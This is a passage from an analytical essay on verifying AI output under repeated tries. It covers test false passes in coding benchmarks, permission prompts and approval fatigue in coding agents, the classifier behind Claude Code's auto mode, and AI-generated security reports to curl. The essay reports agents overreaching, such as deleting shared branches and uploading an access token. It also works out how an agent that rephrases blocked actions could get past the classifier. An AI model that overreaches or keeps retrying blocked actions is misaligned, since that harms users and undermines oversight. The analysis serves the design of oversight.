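| All later tries | 2.9 | 4.8 | 63% | 0 |

On every try, 4% of passing solutions to easy problems are wrong, as are 63% of passing solutions to hard ones. Passing solutions from later tries are more likely to be wrong because more of the remaining problems are hard. After two tries, fewer than one easy problem and about 18 hard ones remain. With unlimited tries, the model gets 72 of the 100 problems right and 28 wrong, so a model that was right 75% of the time on its first try would do better.

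The same shift affects training, because developers often build training data by sampling a model many times per problem and keeping the solutions that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* calls a large number of samples a "probability amplifier" because it lets in solutions to very hard problems that would almost never have passed in a small sample.

### Charging for false approvals

Stroebl and colleagues studied how many tries a user should allow when wrong code does harm. They gave each correct answer one point and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for each false approval. The score was zero if nothing passed within the limit, and they deducted nothing for computing. They shuffled the order of 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit from 1 to 200 tries.

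With no penalty for false approvals, extra tries never made the result worse. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The best limit was often below ten, and when the penalty was high enough it was zero, so the user did better not to use the model. The results varied more at low penalties. False approvals built up slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, so their best limits were much higher, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

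In the table above, the second try adds 8.5 correct answers and 6.1 wrong ones, so it is worth making if a wrong answer loses 1 point but not if it loses 2. The third try adds more wrong answers than correct ones. The best limit is therefore two tries when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, and one try when it is 2 or 4. When the penalty is 8, the best limit is zero, because even the first try gains 56 points and loses 88. When the penalty is below about 0.6, no limit is needed, because further tries gain more points than they lose even on the hard problems.

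This limit is a compromise for a user who cannot tell which problems are hard. At a charge of 4, a user who could tell would retry the easy problems without limit and skip the hard ones, earning 48 points on average, compared with 12 for trying every problem once. Knowing which problems are hard can therefore be worth more than choosing a good limit.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the proof is valid. So in the formula for the ceiling, f is zero and p/s equals 1, which means that enough tries will solve any problem the model has some chance of solving.

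A proof checker can still reject a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time. Another try can fix this unless the checker rejects every valid proof the model can produce, and Stroebl and colleagues say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. The number of tries can then depend on computing costs alone. An accepted proof establishes only the formal statement as written, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim.

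### False passes in newer benchmarks

Recent studies mostly use SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent must fix a real reported problem in an open-source Python project. The agent submits a code change, called a patch, that must pass the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for quality.

Researchers find more false passes when they look harder. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively. It had GPT-5 write tests for the code each fix affects, then write faulty versions of the correct fix that still passed, and then write more tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents,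 or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

One task asked for a change to how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, but 25 patches left out the step that converts it. They passed because the original test used only a password that was already text. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found faulty logic in 47 and an incomplete fix in 35.

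Stronger tests can also be too strict. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required incidental details of the reference solution. One test required a program's output to be at most 42 characters long, only because the original programmer had chosen that limit. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the 20%. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of all those that had passed. Overly strict tests are a particular danger with retries, because a system that cannot get a correct solution accepted will keep trying until something else passes.

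Newer models show little of the link Stroebl and colleagues found between weakness and false passes. *SWE-ABS* reports scores under the old and new tests for 29 models using the same simple agent. The share of passing patches that also passed the new tests (the new score divided by the old) was 78% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 70% for Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model. But it was also 78% for gpt-oss-120b, which passed only about a third as many tasks as Claude. Each model submitted one patch per task, so the weak models probably passed mainly on easy tasks. These figures do not show what would happen if they kept retrying hard tasks.

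The harm from false approvals still matters with a strong model. For every 100 tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus produced 58 patches that passed both sets of tests and 16 that passed only the original ones. If a wrong patch did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a correct one did good, a user who accepted every patch that passed the original tests would be worse off after even one try per task.

Tests also miss things that a project's maintainers care about. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI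 contributions. Maintainers may reject a patch for reasons other than incorrect code, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

False passes are much rarer where the test writers set out to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) used problems from LiveCodeBench, which takes its tasks and tests from programming competitions. Of 216 passing patches that differed from the reference solution, a further check rejected four, or 1.9%. The paper also cites a rate of 6.5% from another sample of 101. These problems are short and precisely specified, and complete tests are harder to write for a large code base.

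Harder tasks do not guarantee better tests. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) it recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit concluded that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4% of all tasks according to AI-assisted reviewers, and in 9% according to human engineers. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues had sampled 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that 97 had at least one false pass, meaning a patch that passed the original tests but failed new ones. The figures differ so much partly because OpenAI counted tasks it judged to be broken, while *SWE-ABS* counted any task with a single false pass.

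### Setting the limit on tries

As with best-of-n, the user can set a quota on tries directly. Let a correct solution be worth 1, a false approval cost x, and a try cost c in computing. Another try is worth making if

p > x·f·(1−p) + c,

where p is the chance that the next solution is correct, given how many have already failed. Suppose a correct patch saves $100 of labour, a false approval costs $400, and a try costs five cents. Someone who counted only computing would keep trying until p fell to 1 in 2,000. If the tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions, the right point to stop is when p falls to about one in two.

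Better tests make more tries worthwhile. If f were 1% in the same example, the user could continue until p fell to about 4%. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened tests for only $2.50 per task, but their method starts from a known correct solution, which a developer with an unsolved problem does not have.

Failures help to show which problems are hard, and *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) uses this to share tries among many problems. Its system gives every unsolved problem one try per round, instead of retrying one problem until it passes. On a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with a perfect approver, a small model given 1,319 tries solved 81% in rounds and 34% the usual way. With a simulated approver that accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, the same number of tries solved 77% in rounds and 68% the usual way. Given more tries, both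 methods ended at 90%, compared with 99% under the perfect approver. Working in rounds solves the easy problems sooner but doesn't increase the final share solved, so the user must still decide when to stop.

The standard for acceptance can also change with the number of tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested this on SWE-bench Verified, with an AI judge that estimated the probability that each patch was correct. When the agent had only one try, requiring a probability of at least 50% reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. The best plan used no judge for one try, a lenient standard for two and a stricter one for four or more. However, the paper treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. Where approving a wrong patch does serious harm, a check can help even for a single try.

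## Permission prompts in a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and contacts other machines on a programmer's behalf. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking such an action. The agent is the proposer, and the user is an approver who may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these *permission prompts* a day.

Most of the actions are harmless, but a false approval can cause irreversible damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from the company's incident log. Its agent deleted branches of a shared code base after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Each time, the agent was trying to finish the user's task but went further than the user intended.

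Repeated permission prompts do harm mainly by using up the user's attention, whereas a system that regenerates code until it passes the tests gains from each extra try. After hundreds of harmless requests, the user expects the next one to be harmless too, and a dangerous one looks much the same. This is usually called *approval fatigue*.

### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts according to the March article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

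A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are fine, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Measuring how many dangerous commands users approve requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

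Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains. These reports show how damage happens but not how often, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

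### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August article describes an experiment that does measure how often people miss a danger. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

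Anthropic gave the same commands to the *classifier* used in Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The article also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
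|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, but they caught only 6. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

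Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The drop fits approval fatigue, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached more prompts. The article does not report whether the researchers placed the dangerous command at random. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, since testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

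That second possibility seriously limits the study. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in support of a decision to make auto mode the default. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results cannot show whether a few careful people catch nearly all dangerous commands or everyone catches some. The experiment also did not measure how many harmless commands each side blocked, which matters because an approver can catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands.

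Willison (2026), an outside developer commenting on the article in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation does not make behaviour safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The sessions involved people's own work, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier tasks. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

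### Evidence from outside the company

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. Most of their mistakes were mild. Of the 34, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

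Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were improper, so participants had frequent reason to stay alert. In real coding work, sessions are long, commands are cryptic and dangerous ones are rare. Yan's result suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention, but it does not show that programmers do better in their daily work.

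*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked, over months, 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code became 22% less frequent between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify both more approvals and fewer comments, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out.

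A laboratory study suggests that a visible mistake restores attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly since the visible failure. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, it is a bad sign for permission prompts, because a long run of harmless commands usually separates one dangerous command from the next.

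Knowing about the danger does not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among those who did not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. All of these figures are self-reported.

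### Asking less often

If each question uses up attention, asking fewer questions might make people safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation with 125 deliberately difficult actions, two-thirds of which a person ought to check or block. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

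r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points per review until levelling off at 20% after 65. If the system asks about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% if it asks about only the riskiest 64% and lets the rest run. Each extra question may catch a dangerous action, but it also makes the reviewer worse at answering later ones.

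Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that asking about everything can be worse, not what the best level is. It also starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If most of the failure comes from habits people bring with them, cutting prompts in one session will help less than it does in the simulation.

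Yan's experiment partly tests this. In one group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions automatically and passed the other 10, including all 7 improper ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46% of the improper actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18. Removing prompts for harmless actions did not make people more careful, although a session of 18 actions may be too short to tire anyone.

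A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the improper actions they were asked about. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action. Yan did not establish why, but the group may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the danger.

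A coding agent could also infer rules from past approvals so that users write fewer by hand, but Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. Their interviews with 18 software practitioners and survey of 115 suggest that it may instead reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learned from such approvals would keep allowing actions that a tired user had approved by mistake.

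Users could also approve a plan once instead of approving every step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command, while plans and previews of file changes give the user much more to judge. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with them. Approving a plan leaves fewer steps for a person to check, but the unchecked steps can still be unsafe because an agent can overstep while carrying out a good plan.

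### What the classifier lets through and what it blocks

Anthropic chose to replace the user with auto mode for most permission decisions. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit the user's project without a check, since a programmer can review and undo such edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and judges whether the user authorised the action. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. The March article tested both on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached:

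| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check cuts wrongful blocks by a factor of about 20 but more than doubles the misses. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how rare overreach is and what each mistake costs. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, then over 100,000 actions the slower check prevents about 8,100 wrongful blocks and lets through about 10 more overreaching actions, or one for every 780 wrongful blocks prevented. If a wrongful block costs only a five-cent retry, the slower check is worthwhile when the average miss does less than $39 of damage. If each wrongful block also takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the threshold is about $800. A programmer working on a disposable prototype should accept the slower check's extra misses, while someone with access to a live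 customer database might prefer the stricter check.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents nine misses among 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The rate also depends on the kind of work. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's instructions deliberately left the limits of the job unclear. Auto mode missed most of the overreaching actions and wrongly blocked a far larger share of harmless ones than Anthropic had reported. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the different workload and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's figures.

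Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. For everyone else, the benefit also depends on how much more the agent does in auto mode. In the August experiment, people approved nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to get the same number approved. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. This suggests that the number of commands grows by much less than eightfold, although completed changes are only a rough guide to that number.

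### A limit on refusals

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. Wrongful blocks therefore do little harm, because the agent can usually finish the job by another route. But an agent trying to take an overreaching step may also propose several versions of it. Salerno and colleagues identify an ambiguity that makes this more likely: a refusal can mean "not this command" or "not this approach", and current prompts do not distinguish the two.

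Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* adds that any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total, that auto mode resumes once the user approves the action, and that users cannot change either limit. Unlike an ordinary quota, these limits count only refused actions, so an agent that stays within its instructions can work for hours without reaching either limit.

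By the formula for repeated tries, if the classifier misses 17% of overreaching actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

1 − 0.83³ = 43%.

The chance that a harmful action gets approved would be 17% if the agent had to stop at its first refusal, and 98% if it had 20 tries. Stopping at the first refusal would be safest, but it would interrupt the user for every wrongful block, about once in 250 harmless actions. A limit of 20 total refusals is workable only because wrongful blocks are rare. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, an agent doing nothing wrong reaches the limit after about 5,000 actions on average. With the fast check alone, it would reach the limit after only about 235 actions.

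The 43% is probably not the true figure, because the tries are unlikely to be independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user's messages stay the same between tries, so if the classifier misreads them, the first try gets through, and if it reads them correctly, it will probably refuse similar versions too. If it judged every version alike, three tries would have the same 17% chance of getting through as one. The true figure could also exceed 43% if the agent's later proposals are harder to judge than its first. Anthropic has not published the rate for repeated tries within a session.

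Once the limit is reached, the decision returns to a person, and none of these studies measured how people answer at that point. Users may look more closely after three refusals in a row, since ordinary prompts carry no such warning. But participants in Yan's experiment approved almost half of the improper actions that a model had referred to them, and a user who has left an agent running for hours may not remember the task well enough to judge the request.

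Some sessions run with nobody available to approve actions. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a session when it reached the limit. According to its later documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, so the limit no longer caps the number of tries in these sessions.

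## Security reports and code contributions to open-source projects

A coding agent works for one user, who can slow it down or switch it off. Anyone can send proposals to an open-source project, so its maintainers, who review and approve changes, have little control over how many arrive. Some proposals are *vulnerability reports*, which describe a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Others are *pull requests*, which propose a change to the code.

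The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) gives a figure of about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, describes its vulnerability reports in his posts almost month by month.

A false approval here is an official vulnerability notice for a harmless flaw, which leads security teams around the world to install an update they don't need. But most of the damage at curl came from the time people spent reading reports before they could decide on them.

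### A prize that attracted guesses

In April 2019, curl began paying a *bug bounty*, a reward for each confirmed vulnerability, through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. The programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, somewhat more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

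The average reward was about $1,150, so a report with one chance in a thousand of being right was worth about $1.15 to its sender. Nobody would spend a day writing a report for that, but many people would spend two minutes asking a chatbot for one. Some senders also believed the chatbot's answers. One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl in convincing detail, but the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the debugging session included as evidence was made up.

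Senders paid nothing to have their reports checked. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team half an hour to three hours each. Even if only three people spent half an hour each, the team spent about 10 person-hours checking reports for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports were right, and 30 when 5% were. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

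Before changing the reward, Stenberg tried several rejection penalties. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as invalid, and curl also banned offenders and ridiculed them in public. Ridicule had some effect, but the lost reputation and the bans had little, because a new HackerOne account is free and a penalty attached to an account can't hurt its owner more than having to replace the account would. A form that required people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.

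### What happened when the money stopped

The curl project stopped paying for security reports on 31 January 2026. Four days later, Stenberg wrote that ending rewards might not make much difference. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl security moves again* that the number of reports had dropped substantially by 25 February, but he was unsure why. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, on the day it stopped paying, and some senders may not have found the new address.

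GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. This was close to a clean test of whether leaving HackerOne had kept the junk reports away. If it had, they should have come back in March. More reports arrived than before, but most were good.

AI tools had also improved in the meantime. When someone on a social network asked what curl had changed to get better reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered that the tools had changed and curl had done nothing different. Removing the prize may have deterred people who submitted guesses, or the same people may have started using software that guessed correctly. The curl record alone can't separate these explanations.

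Evidence from other projects is mixed. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). This was half a year after the junk had disappeared from curl, so better tools had not ended it everywhere, though Google was still offering a prize.

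However, bounties do not always lead to a surge in reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly over the year in which curl's rose sharply. Projects that pay nothing can also see a surge. At Stenberg's talk in February, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty described a 600% increase in reports. Money is only one of the rewards for finding vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), a security company, advertised the six curl vulnerabilities its software had found months after curl had stopped paying for them.

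Ending rewards probably reduced junk reports at curl, though nobody can say by how much. This is my best reading of the evidence, and it would be hard to defend as a measurement.

### More good reports than people to handle them

By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. In April, Stenberg (2026) noted in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told him they saw the same trend.

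Although the confirmed rate is back at its old level, curl now receives many more reports. Of the first 415 reports in the bounty programme, 15% described vulnerabilities, 19% were ordinary bugs or similar, and 66% were neither. In 2026, about 43% described ordinary bugs. The table applies these shares to a period in which curl would once have received 100 reports. It assumes that 2024 had the same mix as the programme's earlier years and that volume has since grown 4.5 times.

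| | At the 2024 rate | At the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 15 | about 70 |
| Ordinary bugs | 19 | about 190 |
| Neither | 66 | about 190 |
| All reports | 100 | 450 |

On this estimate, even the useless reports nearly tripled, although their share fell. The useful ones increased far more, and they take longer to handle. A reviewer can close a fabricated report after finding that the function it names does not exist. When a report describes a real bug, someone has to decide whether an attacker could use it and, if so, fix it, find the version that introduced it and publish a notice. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that this work takes hours to days per issue. He also quoted an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing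 them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, not including any fixes. This works out to nine cents to generate each finding and $36 to review it.

Bug bounties were designed when finding flaws was the hard part. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund run through HackerOne that had paid curl's rewards for years, stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% of payouts going to discovery and 20% to repair, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said that AI was speeding up discovery and cited the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, the company's statements left it unclear whether the problem was junk reports or too many good ones. These problems need different remedies,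 because a charge on bad reports does not reduce the number of good ones.

People often advised Stenberg to ignore the AI reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replied that most of them were accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw because of how someone found it does not make users safer. The curl project also cannot dismiss every minor vulnerability, because reporters can appeal to the programme that issues official vulnerability numbers, and someone else would then assign the number.

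The rare serious report is another reason for projects to keep reading what they receive. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw that curl had rated "high" since 2023. A project that read only a random half of its reports would have had a 50% chance of missing it.

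In July, curl set a quota of zero and accepted no vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Maintainers rested and returned to neglected work, and no emergency arose. The feared pile-up did not appear immediately afterwards, and Stenberg's weekly email of 23 August describes only a trickle of reports. In September he cleared the queue, confirming thirteen vulnerabilities, but the next wave arrived the same week. The closure gave the team a rest without lowering the later rate of reports. It also risked delaying an urgent fix. If someone had found September's serious flaw in early July, curl would not have looked at the report until August.

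By late October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day. Since 26 October, it has required reporters to post anything below "high" severity publicly (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of past submissions fell below that level. Each report still takes the same amount of work, but outsiders can help with it. Attackers can also read about publicly reported flaws before a fix is released, so the most serious ones remain private.

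The project also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. An early test came on 5 November, when Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, and eleven of those were still unfixed two weeks later. The 11% confirmation rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 15%, because the standard had risen.

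The pressure on curl has eased at times but has not gone away. In the third week of November, it received eight reports and confirmed none. By mid-November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with the 55 it had projected in May for the whole year. In the week to 5 December, Anthropic sent another 25 findings, and Stenberg postponed them all until after the next release, which already had 19 notices waiting.

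### Asking reporters for a deposit

In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the programmer Bram Cohen proposes that anyone who wants a bounty should first deposit about $100. His company has spent a lot of engineering time on bad reports. He argues that reports with a 1% chance of being right used to be rare, because working out a possible attack took more effort than checking it. Now, he says, such a report is worth submitting, and whoever offers the bounty has to check it.

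Let V be the reward, D the deposit and a the approval chance. If the proposer loses the deposit on rejection and has no other costs, a report is worth sending when aV exceeds (1 − a)D, which means when

a > D / (V + D).

With a $100 deposit and curl's old average reward of $1,150, the threshold is 8%. The share of reports that were right was above this before 2025 and below it in 2025, so the deposit might have removed much of the junk while leaving the typical earlier report worth sending. But the threshold depends heavily on the reward a reporter hopes for, falling from 17% for a $500 reward to 1% for a $10,000 one. Stenberg said in his talk that every report came labelled critical, so many reporters may have been hoping for large rewards. A deposit also does little to deter someone who believes a chatbot's claim that the flaw is real.

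Cohen would soften the rule by returning the deposit for any honest effort, even a mistaken one. This protects beginners, but the people whose time the deposit was supposed to save would have to judge whether each reporter was sincere, and AI can make a careless report look diligent. Cohen expects arguments over what counts as honest and suggests that the deposit might have to become a fee that the project could choose to refund. He also warns that swindlers could set up bounties for fake projects full of security holes and keep the money.

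Some programmes on HackenProof, a bounty platform, charge a deposit for each report. The programme's owner sets the amount, and HackenProof promises in its *Report Submission Requirements* to refund it in full if the report earns a bounty or duplicates a valid one. In HackenProof's audits the payment is non-refundable, which makes it a fee. The refund for duplicates matters more now that many people run the same AI tools on the same code and find the same flaws. Without it, a reporter could lose money on a valid report because someone else submitted the same flaw first.

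Under the refund rule, however, someone who reports a real bug that isn't a vulnerability loses the payment, because the report earns no bounty. About 43% of the reports curl received in 2026 were of this kind, and most of them led to improvements. HackenProof gives no figures on how charging has changed the number or quality of reports, so the case for deposits still rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

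A reader's comment under Cohen's post describes a way to penalise rejected reports without collecting money in advance. Sherlock, a company that runs security audits, reportedly pays researchers only if they have at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. Someone with two valid findings out of nine submissions would be paid, but would lose the payment after a tenth, invalid report, because the share would fall to exactly 20%. Opening a new account helps less against this rule than against a ban, because an account earns nothing until it has two valid findings.

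Stenberg has considered charging reporters and decided against it for now. His practical objections are that taking payments from many countries is complicated and that refunds and disputes would create more work for the team. A platform that already holds users' money, as HackenProof does, could handle most of that. His other objection, that a charge would keep out some people who have found real flaws, is harder to answer. Most people who report to curl are doing so for the first time, so an exemption for trusted reporters would help few of them. If a charge deters them, the harm falls mostly on curl's users, who are left with the flaw.

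Now that curl pays nothing, a deposit would fit it even less well. With V at zero, the threshold is 100%, so a reporter who is 90% sure would expect to lose $10 by submitting. Deposits suit programmes that pay for findings and receive mostly bad ones, as curl did in 2025. A year later, both the bounty and the junk reports were gone, and a deposit refunded for every good report would not have shortened the queue of good reports.

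### A limit on open pull requests

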